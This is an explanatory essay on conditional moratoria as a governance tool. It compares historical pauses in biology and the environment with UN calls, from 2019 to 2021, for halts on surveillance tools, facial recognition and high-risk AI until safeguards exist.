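# Conditional moratoria on AI: pausing a technology until safeguards exist, from facial recognition to frontier training

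## What a conditional moratorium is and what it must specify

A conditional moratorium is a halt on an activity until a stated condition is met. Biologists, environmental negotiators and arms-control diplomats used such moratoria long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. They entered AI policy in earnest around 2019, when human-rights bodies and campaigners began asking governments to stop using facial recognition until the law could protect the people being scanned. Since 2023, others have asked for a halt on training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

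The word "moratorium" goes back to Roman law, in which an imperial edict could let a debtor pay late. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, somewhere between consent and prohibition. Afterwards, the activity may resume as before, resume under controls, or end permanently. The paper draws on twelve historical cases because no previous study had used more than two.

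### Neighbouring instruments

A ban has no planned end, but a moratorium can also work as a ban. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an article on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, points out that this happens when a moratorium's conditions are so onerous or so vague that nobody could ever meet them. The article gives germ line gene therapy, the alteration of human DNA in ways that children inherit, as an example. Conversely, *An anatomy of digital technology bans* observes that measures called "bans" rarely prohibit a technology completely, so a measure's terms are a safer guide to its effect than its title.

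A law with an expiry date ends on that date whatever has happened in the meantime. California's 2019 statute against combining facial recognition with police body cameras, for example, ran until 1 January 2023, and nobody had to show that anything had improved by then. The Policing Project's *The Growing World of Face Recognition Legislation* reserves "moratorium" for such fixed-term halts. But Spivack and Garvie (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, use the word for both "time-bound" moratoria, which run for a set period, and "directive" moratoria, which run until a legislature acts. Of the two, only directive moratoria are fully conditional.

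A moratorium lifts for everyone at once, whereas a licensing rule forbids an activity by default and approves applicants one at a time. In October 2022 a committee of Canada's House of Commons recommended what it called a moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industry. According to Citizen Lab's *A Good Start* (2022), the recommendation exempted any use that had a judge's authorisation or followed consultation with the federal privacy commissioner. A police force could meet those terms the day after the rule took effect, so the recommendation was closer to a licensing rule.

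"Pause" is the loosest of these words. It can mean any halt, with or without legal force. In a voluntary pause, the people carrying out the activity agree to stop without being compelled. *Biometrics and facial recognition technology* (Kind 2019) proposed one for facial recognition in Britain, citing the British insurance industry's 2001 agreement to restrict its use of genetic tests. The weakness of a voluntary pause is that participants can resume whenever they choose. Herzog and Parson note that a group that binds itself often has only moral pressure to make its members comply.

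### Five terms

Herzog and Parson name three things that anyone writing a moratorium has to settle: its scope, who adopts it and is subject to it, and the conditions for ending it. Disputes over AI are often about how a moratorium ends, so it helps to split the third item into three, which gives a complete text five terms.

The scope specifies which activities must stop, and for whom. The release condition is what must be true before the halt may end. It can be an outside event or the result of a procedure, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. The judge is the person or body with authority to decide that the condition has been met. Drafters often fail to name one, which lets each side interpret a phrase like "until adequate safeguards exist" as it wants. *What's in a Pause?*, an essay on halting AI development, similarly argues that any broad moratorium needs a mechanism for making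 decisions, because the technology will soon outrun a fixed policy. The default determines whether the halt continues or lapses if nobody decides. Enforcement covers who checks compliance and what a violator stands to lose.

Real proposals can leave a lot unspecified. In March 2022, Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and research fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, asked the same Canadian committee for a national moratorium on police use of facial recognition (Khoo 2022, *Cynthia Khoo Delivers Testimony to the Standing Committee*). She wanted it to last "until and unless" the technology proved reliable as well as necessary and proportionate to legitimate aims. Her request and the committee's later recommendation compare as follows.

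| Term | Khoo's request | The committee's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Police use, nationwide | Use by federal police and Canadian industry |
| Release condition | Proof of reliability, necessity and proportionality | Consultation with the privacy commissioner, or a judge's authorisation |
| Judge of the condition | Not named | A court on one route, unclear on the other |
| Default | The halt continues | The halt continues |
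| Enforcement | Not named | Not named |

The empty last row matters in practice. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022), the official transcript, Khoo described the case of Clearview AI, a company that collected some three billion face images from the web and sold police the ability to search them. Canada's private-sector privacy law already prohibited this, but the privacy commissioner could not issue orders or impose fines and would have had to take the company to court.

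Enforcement between states depends first on whether a text is legally binding. Treaties bind the states that have accepted them, and statutes bind within a country. Soft law, which includes UN reports and most UN resolutions, recommends conduct without creating a legal duty. The human-rights calls for AI moratoria are soft law. So is the 2010 invitation from the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which asked governments to consider holding off from climate engineering that might harm biodiversity. SRM360 reports that no country has adopted such a halt, and Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* criticizes the common practice of calling the invitation a moratorium. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted a binding form of restriction, a treaty amendment against marine geoengineering. Herzog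 and Parson point out, however, that neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the protocol. Soft commitments sometimes make binding ones easier to reach. RSIS (2024) gives the example of nuclear powers that announced a halt to weapons tests before negotiations began on a treaty to ban them.

### One halt, written twice

The default attracts less attention than the other terms and may matter more than any of them. Take an invented town with a nine-member council. The council wants its police to stop using facial recognition while it writes rules on warrants and audits, and it has two drafts in front of it:

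- "The police shall not use facial recognition for one year, while the council prepares rules."
- "The police shall not use facial recognition until the council adopts rules."

After a year, four members back a set of rules, four think the rules are too weak, and the ninth is absent, so no text gets the five votes it needs. Under the first draft, the police switch the system back on the next morning with no rules in place, while under the second it stays off. The members, their opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes result from the drafts alone.

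The two drafts differ in who needs the fifth vote. Under the first, residents who want protection must find it before the deadline, and the police chief only has to wait. The second shifts that burden to the chief, so opponents of the technology only have to stall. The default also affects how people act during the year, because they can anticipate it. A police department that expects the halt to lapse has little reason to help write strict rules, and an opponent who expects it to continue has little reason to accept any rules as good enough.

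Drafters can compromise by setting a renewable term. For climate engineering, Herzog and Parson suggest an initial term of perhaps ten years, with the option of extending it on terms that reflect what researchers have learned. This requires a periodic decision, but one side still loses by default if no decision is made, so readers should check what the text says happens in that case.

### Use or development, law or tests

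A use moratorium stops people from selling or deploying a technology for stated purposes but lets laboratories keep improving it. A development moratorium stops people from building or training the technology, either entirely or above a stated level, such as an amount of computing power. Canada's privacy commissioner told parliamentarians in May 2019 that he thought a ban or moratorium was more likely to make sense for specific uses of facial recognition than for the technology as a whole, because some uses, even in policing, might serve the public good (openparliament.ca, 2019).

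Whether a moratorium covers use or development affects how it could be lifted. Testers can examine the finished product during a use moratorium, but a development moratorium may forbid the work that would produce the evidence for ending it. Herzog and Parson discuss this problem in other fields. Researchers who feared that engineered microbes would escape could study containment without continuing the risky experiments, so it was easy to say what should stop. This is harder in climate engineering, because scientists need field trials to learn what large interventions do, and these trials differ from the interventions themselves only in degree. One proposal they discuss sets a high threshold above which everything stops and a much lower one below which research may proceed, and leaves the range between them to be decided later. Anyone drafting a halt on AI training must similarly draw a line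 across a continuum.

Release conditions also come in two kinds. A legal-procedural safeguard is a protection provided by law or process, such as a statute, a warrant requirement, an impact assessment, independent oversight or a right to a remedy. A technical safety demonstration is evidence, from tests or analysis, that the system itself behaves acceptably. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI treaty covers both. Article 12 concerns reliability, including robustness, security and accuracy, which technical standards can help verify. Article 14 concerns remedies and requires that people whose rights an AI system has harmed have access to information they can use to challenge the decision.

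Khoo's condition combines reliability, which is largely a matter for testers, with necessity and proportionality, which are legal judgments. A use is necessary if no less intrusive means would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if the gain justifies the intrusion on people's rights. She insisted on both the technical and the legal tests because, in her view, facial recognition without any bias would threaten rights as much as a biased system does, or more. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, likewise warns campaigners not to rely on error rates alone. Vendors will reduce the errors, and a more accurate system is also more effective for surveillance. Legal conditions cannot replace technical ones either, since even a strict warrant requirement is no evidence that a model behaves as its developers intend.

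### Why ask for a moratorium rather than a ban

When a member of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics asked Khoo to confirm that she wanted a moratorium, she explained why she had not asked for a ban. She said a moratorium would give time to investigate further, for instance through a judicial inquiry, and to work out whether police should use the technology at all, and if so, in what circumstances and with what safeguards. It would then give time to put those safeguards in place. She did not rule out an eventual ban. Spivack and Garvie note that Virginia's legislature reasoned similarly in 2013, when it halted government use of drones for two years so that lawmakers could write rules with the police and others.

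There are also tactical reasons to seek a moratorium rather than a ban. ARTICLE 19 reports a campaigner's view that demanding a ban can be "the end of the conversation" with a government that intends to use the technology anyway. A moratorium also attracts a wider coalition, because people who think an activity is simply wrong can vote for a moratorium alongside people who only want to know the risks. Herzog and Parson expect principled opponents to settle for a moratorium mainly when they lack the votes for a ban. A hasty ban can also have unintended effects. San Francisco had to amend its ban on facial recognition after officials realised that it stopped city employees from unlocking their work phones with their faces.

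One objection is that the halt itself goes too far. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who testified beside Khoo, wanted regulation "with a scalpel, not an axe", and mentioned hospitals that use the technology to monitor patients who cannot speak. Khoo agreed that regulation should be precise, but said that working out what to restrict takes time and that stopping in the meantime is a sound way to prevent harm.

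Campaigners on Khoo's own side worry that asking for a halt until safeguards exist concedes that some set of safeguards would be enough, which a ban does not. ARTICLE 19 warns that permissive rules can encourage and legitimise the use of a technology. Just Security's commentary raises the opposite fear, that the halt never ends because nobody can agree on what would count as adequate governance. It cites commercial whaling, where a pause that governments adopted in 1982, pending an assessment of whale stocks, has effectively become a ban.

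Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of moratorium. One that lapses by default is more likely to lead to use under weak rules or none, while one that continues by default is more likely to become a ban that no legislature voted for. Herzog and Parson stress that a moratorium resolves nothing by itself. It allows time for research, bargaining and lawmaking, but most of the eighteen climate-engineering proposals they collected never explained what the halt was supposed to achieve, or how.

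## Earlier conditional pauses in biology and the environment, 1974 to 2017

Scientists lifted most of the best-known pause in biology after seven months. Governments have kept the pause on commercial whaling for forty years, although they had promised to reconsider it by 1990. Both pauses had release conditions that mentioned scientific assessment, and scientists produced usable assessments for both. The outcomes differed mainly because of who had to agree before the activity could restart.

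### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories asked only for care in experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

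The halt was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt would continue by default, and the signatories accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also admitted that they were acting on potential risk, since hardly any data existed.

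Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. The letter carried no penalties, but it probably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, were among those giving it up.

About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, conceded that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. The first half of the release condition was therefore unmet, so the participants relied on the second. They agreed that most work could proceed if the containment matched the estimated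 risk, and described four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks, showering on the way out and treating all waste. The levels for riskier work also required bacteria too weak to multiply freely outside the laboratory. The participants expected such strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, though the best ones were still in development.

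Some experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The containment levels were provisional, to be used until national authorities wrote their own codes. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and required its grant holders, but not privately funded companies, to follow them. Half a century after the pause, NIH (2026) still describes the guidelines as a term and condition of its awards, but in August 2026 its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy for all biohazards.

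Asilomar has a weakness as a model, because the people who decided the work could resume were largely the people who wanted to do it. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made it easier to reach agreement within four days.

### Commercial whaling, 1982 to the present

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body through which governments set catch limits, voted to reduce every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. Members agreed to keep the decision under review, using the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, they were to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. The zero limits would remain unless members agreed on new ones.

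Catch limits appear in an annex to the 1946 whaling treaty, and amending the annex takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Opponents of whaling won that majority in 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, and set the limits to zero. The rule has favoured them since then. Raising the limits takes the same majority, so any group with more than a quarter of the votes can keep them at zero.

By the early 1990s the International Whaling Commission's scientists had produced what its members had asked for, a formula that calculated cautious catch limits from population estimates and past catches. In 1993 the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the Commission would not adopt it. The members accepted the formula a year later but refused to use it until they had also agreed on inspection rules, which they never did. By then many of them opposed whaling on principle,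 regardless of population estimates. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to resume commercial hunting received 27 votes in favor and 41 against, when changing the catch limits would have required 51 in favor.

The whaling moratorium now restrains mostly countries that don't want to hunt whales, because the whaling nations have opted out of it or left the Commission. Norway is exempt under the treaty because it formally objected to the 1982 decision, and it has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland left the Commission and rejoined with a reservation. Japan hunted for years under an exemption for scientific research, then withdrew in 2019.

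### Driftnets, 1989 to 1992

Driftnets hang like curtains in the open sea, and in the 1980s a single boat could set tens of kilometres of them a night. They caught squid and tuna, but also dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended a moratorium on large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992. Under an unusually explicit release clause, a region could avoid the halt, or lift it later, if it had effective conservation measures to prevent unacceptable damage. Those measures had to be based on "statistically sound analysis" done jointly by the countries with an interest in the region's fisheries.

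The fishing nations therefore had to supply the evidence, and all the parties concerned had to judge it together, which gave coastal states an effective veto. Observers on North Pacific squid boats counted what came up in the nets, and scientists from both sides pooled the counts in 1991, but their governments drew opposite conclusions from them. That December the Assembly noted that nobody had shown that the damage could be fully prevented. It called for a worldwide moratorium by the end of 1992, this time open-ended and with no release clause.

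Neither resolution was legally binding, yet Japan, South Korea and Taiwan withdrew their large high-seas fleets at about the deadline. American trade law helps to explain why. Under a 1971 statute, the president could already restrict fish imports from countries that undermined conservation agreements. A 1992 statute went further, providing for port closures for offending vessels and import bans on fish and sport-fishing equipment. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the threat to its exports probably mattered more than the vote. Illegal driftnetting continued, notably in the Mediterranean, but the big Pacific fleets did not return.

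### Sterile seeds and geoengineering, 2000 and 2010

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have tried conditional halts with less pressure behind them. In 2000 they considered what critics called "Terminator" technology, crops engineered to produce sterile seeds so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. The parties recommended that governments approve no field tests until adequate data could justify them. Commercial use was to wait longer, until strictly controlled assessments had covered effects on ecosystems, food security and farmers' livelihoods, and had confirmed the conditions for safe use.

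Splitting the release into stages was sensible because field tests could supply evidence for the later decision on sales. But the parties named no body to judge either stage, so each government would decide for itself. In 2006 some governments wanted to allow case-by-case approvals, but the parties reaffirmed the original text. No company has ever sold such seeds. This is hard to credit to the convention, because Monsanto, the largest seed company involved, had publicly promised in October 1999, months before the parties met, not to commercialise them. India and Brazil also passed their own binding restrictions.

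The parties' 2010 invitation to pause climate engineering, or geoengineering, is even vaguer. The pause is meant to last until there is an "adequate scientific basis" and "appropriate consideration" of the risks, though small studies in controlled settings are exempt. Again, the parties appointed no one to judge whether these conditions had been met. When a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada in 2012 to feed plankton, Canadian officials investigated it under Canada's own environmental law.

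### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or more contagious, often to find out whether it could evolve that way in nature. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October 2014 that it would stop new funding for experiments likely to have this effect on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses in mammals. Surveillance and the testing of natural strains could continue. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, after advice from a federal biosecurity board and public meetings at the National Academies.

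The announcement covered the five terms better than any of the international texts did. It defined the scope by the expected result of an experiment. The government itself would judge when the halt could end, and the halt would continue until then. Agencies enforced it by withholding funds, but this had limits. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that officials had stopped work under federal contracts, but that researchers who already held grants faced only a voluntary pause.

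NIH initially wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. The pause eventually stalled more than 20, and about half later received exemptions, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses*. One exempted project involved breeding a MERS virus that infects mice more readily. An agency head could grant an exemption by stating in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

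Officials planned on six months for advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish in under a year, but the process took 38 months. The White House published its guidance only on 9 January 2017, days before a change of administration. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was the most important agency because NIH is part of it, and HHS explained that adopting the guidance would satisfy the requirement for lifting the pause. HHS then spent eleven months on its own version. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the halt on 19 December 2017, the day that version came out.

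A licensing rule replaced the pause. A department-level panel would review each proposal that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it, and applicants had to show that no safer method would answer the question equally well. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said this was no great change, because the agency had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the moratorium. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported his view alongside that of a scientist who still doubted that the work would do more good than harm. The moratorium could end once the government finished writing a policy, whether or not that disagreement was settled. When it ended, officials had yet to decide what would happen to a handful of the paused studies, according to a *Science* report carried in the University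 of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

### The renewed American pause, 2025 to 2026

The United States went through much of this again after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order that called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had completed a new policy. Their 120-day deadline passed in early September without one, and a former NIH contractor who had reviewed the drafts told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The suspension reached well beyond influenza. The Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended awards for tuberculosis research.

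The U.S. Government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy replaces the pause with an outright ban on federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous work, and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. The suspension now continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. Forty projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were to stay suspended in the meantime, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too tightly, according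 to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### When pauses end

The table compares who could write the safeguards with who controlled the money, permits or market access.

| Pause | Who could write the safeguards | Who had leverage | Planned timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar participants, then NIH | NIH, over its grant holders | Meeting in early 1975 | Mostly lifted in February 1975 |
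| Whaling | Three-quarters of the voting members | Each government, over its own fleet | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
| Driftnets | All concerned countries jointly | The United States, over its imports | Halt by mid-1992, later the end of 1992 | Release clause dropped, still in force |
| Sterile seeds and geoengineering | No designated body | Each government | None | Still in force |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | White House and HHS | The same | Under one year | Lifted after 38 months |
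| Gain-of-function, 2025 | White House | Federal funding agencies | Policy by September 2025 | Policy in July 2026, with a funding ban |

A pause ended through its own release condition only where a single institution or government could both write the safeguards and make funding depend on them. It could then lift the pause without persuading those who opposed lifting it. The whaling and driftnet texts gave such opponents a veto, and under the biodiversity decisions there was nobody to declare the condition met.

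Unified control made it possible to end a pause but did not ensure that it ended on time. Only the recombinant-DNA pause kept to its timetable, and the scientists arranging the meeting were also the ones whose experiments were on hold. The officials who ran the later pauses lost little by taking longer. In 2014 the exemptions probably further reduced the pressure to finish, because they let the most urgent projects go ahead.

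The arrangement also has drawbacks. An institution that writes the safeguards and then judges them can make them as strict or as lax as it likes, and it controls only the research it funds. NIH could not stop a privately funded laboratory in 1976, and the White House conceded in 2026 that it would need new legislation to do so. The evidence is also thin, because all three American pauses concern biology and rely on the same funding agency, so they are close to being a single case.

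### A wider survey

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has been collecting cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology. His list has about 160 candidates and covers restraint of any kind, not only conditional pauses. His essay for Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes a selection. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most never produced a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than people at the time expected, and that historians probably undercount it because weapons that nobody built leave little trace.

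The undercount is real, but a list of technologies that people gave up also leaves out the failed attempts at restraint, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Maas acknowledges that motives are another difficulty. Some governments dropped a project out of fear or because of a treaty, while others decided that it was too expensive or would not work. One of his examples is Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected strongly, but the air force launched the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary, so it is hard to say how much restraint was involved. The same doubt applies to the sterile seeds, which Monsanto had renounced before any government asked it to.

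Maas defines restraint as holding back indefinitely, so few of his cases had a release condition. They are more useful for studying whether a pause can begin, and cannot be used to test whether control over money helps one end. He finds that restraint came more easily when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, when a single institution owned the project, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weak or absent in AI, which several companies develop at once and can sell at every stage.

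## The UN human-rights calls of 2019 to 2021 and their conditions

The UN officials who called for moratoria on surveillance technology and AI between 2019 and 2021 could only make recommendations and had no control over funding, permits or market access. They made these recommendations in three reports to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states. David Kaye, an American law professor, wrote the first as a Special Rapporteur, an unpaid independent expert whom the Council appoints to study one subject. The other two came from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), then headed by Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile.

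### Surveillance tools, 2019

*Surveillance and human rights* (2019), Kaye's report to the UN Human Rights Council, examined the private trade in tools for spying on particular people. It did not cover mass interception of communications. One of its main examples was Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab had found it used against people in 45 countries. The report also covered facial recognition, citing reports that the Chinese government used it to pick out Uighurs by their appearance.

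Export controls did little to restrain this trade. The main international arrangement had 42 participating states, was not binding, and aimed to protect international security rather than human rights. When Kaye presented the report that June, he said surveillance tools were "not subject to any effective global or national control", according to Freedex's *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019).

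Kaye asked states to stop the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until a safeguards regime that complied with human rights was in place. He said governments should grant no export licences until they had convincing evidence either that technical means could confine the tools to lawful purposes or that the tools would go only to countries where an independent and impartial court had to authorise their use. Companies should stop selling and supporting the tools until they had shown that they had adopted adequate measures to prevent or mitigate abuse, including audits, complaints procedures and kill switches triggered by misuse.

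Either a technical demonstration of safety or a legal-procedural safeguard would satisfy the licensing condition. The technical route looks nearly impossible for spyware, because whether the police may lawfully hack a phone depends on who owns it and what they suspect the owner of, and software cannot establish either. Kill switches and misuse alarms can limit abuse, but somebody still has to recognise it as abuse. Exporters would therefore have had to rely mainly on the buying country's courts, and somebody would have had to decide whether those courts were independent.

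Kaye did not say who that should be. He saw no reason to take companies at their word, and he wrote that a system for controlling targeted surveillance "hardly exists". He proposed that the Human Rights Council set up a working group or task force on digital surveillance, but only to monitor abuses and make recommendations.

### Facial recognition at protests, 2020

OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* appeared in June 2020, a month after the killing of George Floyd set off worldwide protests against racism and police violence. The Council had commissioned it two years earlier. Two of its recommendations on facial recognition are hard to reconcile. States should never use the technology to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly, and they should also place a moratorium on its use "in the context of peaceful assemblies".

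The first recommendation sets no condition for lifting it, so it is a ban. If it stays in force after the moratorium ends, the police could presumably use facial recognition at a protest only to look for people suspected of serious crimes, such as violence or the use of firearms. But a live system finds a suspect by processing every face in view, which OHCHR noted interferes with the privacy of the whole crowd. OHCHR also cited doubts that facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate. If those doubts are right, no safeguard could justify lifting the moratorium.

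The moratorium was to last "at least until" the responsible authorities could demonstrate that they complied with privacy and data-protection standards, and that the technology had no significant accuracy issues or discriminatory impacts. States also had to carry out five recommendations, listed in paragraph 53(j):

1. Conduct human-rights due diligence, meaning a systematic check for harm to people's rights, before deploying the technology and throughout its life cycle.
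2. Establish effective, independent and impartial oversight, for instance by a data-protection authority, and consider requiring an independent body's authorisation before each use at an assembly.
3. Adopt strict privacy and data-protection laws on collecting, keeping and analysing personal data, including facial templates, the digital representations that the software compares.
4. Be transparent about the use of the technology at assemblies, by consulting the public, experts and civil society, and by disclosing what the authorities bought, from whom, and how accurate it is.
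5. When relying on private companies, request that they conduct due diligence of their own and ensure that the technology's design includes data-protection and non-discrimination requirements.

Some of these conditions are weaker than they appear. A government could satisfy the second half of item 2 by considering prior authorisation and then rejecting it. Elsewhere in the report, OHCHR said it preferred authorisation by a judicial body and wanted any use to be open to challenge in court, but it made neither a condition for lifting the moratorium. Item 1 cannot be completed before the moratorium ends, because due diligence has to continue for as long as the police use the system, so a government can offer only a first assessment and a promise to continue.

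OHCHR also said that governments that went ahead regardless should have a clear legal basis, tell people when cameras may be recording them, and immediately delete everything except footage needed to investigate violent crimes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2020) summarised the result as "ideally" a moratorium, with due diligence and other requirements where facial recognition was already in use. This was realistic, since many police forces already had the technology, but it also let a government treat the conditions for lifting a moratorium as operating rules and never pause its use.

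At the launch, a reporter asked whether the moratorium covered places such as subways. Peggy Hicks, a director at OHCHR, replied that the office had not officially called for a halt beyond protests, but that the same standards applied "across the board", according to the transcript from OHCHR (2020). She added that Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

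### High-risk AI, 2021

Fifteen months later, Bachelet took the step that Hicks had left open. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) goes beyond facial recognition to cover AI in policing, welfare, employment and social media. In paragraph 59, Bachelet asks states for a ban and two separate moratoria.

The ban covers AI applications that nobody can operate without violating international human-rights law. Earlier in the report, Bachelet gave two examples: governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and systems that sort people into groups on prohibited grounds such as race.

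The broader moratorium covers the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights, "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". Bachelet defined neither "high risk" nor "adequate". She listed sectors that regulators should tackle first: law enforcement, national security, criminal justice, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance. If every AI system used in those sectors were high-risk, the moratorium would have covered much of what governments and large employers did with AI. The press release, which Scoop published as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), replaced "high risk" with "serious risk", but the new term is no easier to apply.

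The narrower moratorium covers the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces, including recognition by voice or walk as well as by face. Bachelet reused the 2020 tests and incorporated the five recommendations by reference. The table sorts them by kind and gives a question each leaves open.

| Condition | Kind | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with privacy and data-protection standards | Legal-procedural | Which standards apply where national law is weak? |
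| No significant accuracy issues | Technical | How many errors are significant, and in what test? |
| No discriminatory impacts | Both | Do small differences between groups count? |
| Human-rights due diligence | Legal-procedural | Who reviews the findings? |
| Independent oversight | Legal-procedural | Must the overseer approve each use in advance? |
| Strict privacy laws | Legal-procedural | How strict? |
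| Transparency and consultation | Legal-procedural | Can public objections stop a deployment? |
| Due diligence by companies | Mostly legal-procedural | What if a company declines? |

Accuracy is the only condition that testing alone can settle. Discrimination belongs in both categories. The software may misidentify members of one group more often, which testers can measure. But the police may also point the cameras at one neighbourhood, or fill their watchlist with members of one minority, and then even software that made no errors would produce a discriminatory result.

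Bachelet, like Khoo in Canada, required both legal and technical conditions to be met before the biometric moratorium could end, while Kaye would have accepted either for export licences. Bachelet's terms were also stricter because the moratorium was to last "at least until" the conditions were met, so meeting them all would not guarantee its end.

The reused 2020 list has items on authorisation and transparency that refer specifically to assemblies, and nobody adapted them to streets and railway stations. Read literally, they require less openness about cameras in a station than about cameras at a protest. That was presumably an oversight, given what Hicks had said about common standards, but a reluctant government could exploit it. The biometric moratorium also omits sales. The broader moratorium probably covers them, because Bachelet used live facial recognition as her example of potentially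 high-risk technology.

### The legal test behind the conditions

The conditions come from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states. Article 17 protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) notes that Article 17, unlike some other articles of the Covenant, does not list the grounds on which a state may interfere. Lawyers have therefore had to work out the limits from the words "arbitrary" and "unlawful".

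The main interpreter is the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the Covenant and are separate from the Human Rights Council. Its *General Comment 16* (1988) explains that an interference is unlawful if no law provides for it, and that even a lawful interference can be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. The law must specify in detail when interference is allowed, and a designated authority must decide case by case. A 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council stated that human-rights bodies had consistently read "unlawful" and "arbitrary" as requiring legality, necessity and proportionality.

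OHCHR set out the full test in 2021. It would apply, for example, to a police force that wanted to scan every face in a busy railway station for a year to find fifty people with outstanding arrest warrants.

- **Legality.** A law that the public can read must say when the police may scan faces, and for whom. A general power to prevent crime would be too vague.
- **Legitimate aim.** Finding fugitives qualifies. Keeping track of the government's critics would not.
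- **Necessity.** The scanning must be capable of finding the fugitives, and no less intrusive method may work equally well. If officers could find most of them at their home addresses, the plan fails here.
- **Proportionality.** The benefit of fifty arrests must justify processing the faces of everyone who uses the station. The police must also count the cumulative effect of other surveillance already in place there.
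- **Non-discrimination.** Neither the watchlist nor the errors may fall unjustifiably on people of a particular race, sex, religion or other protected status.

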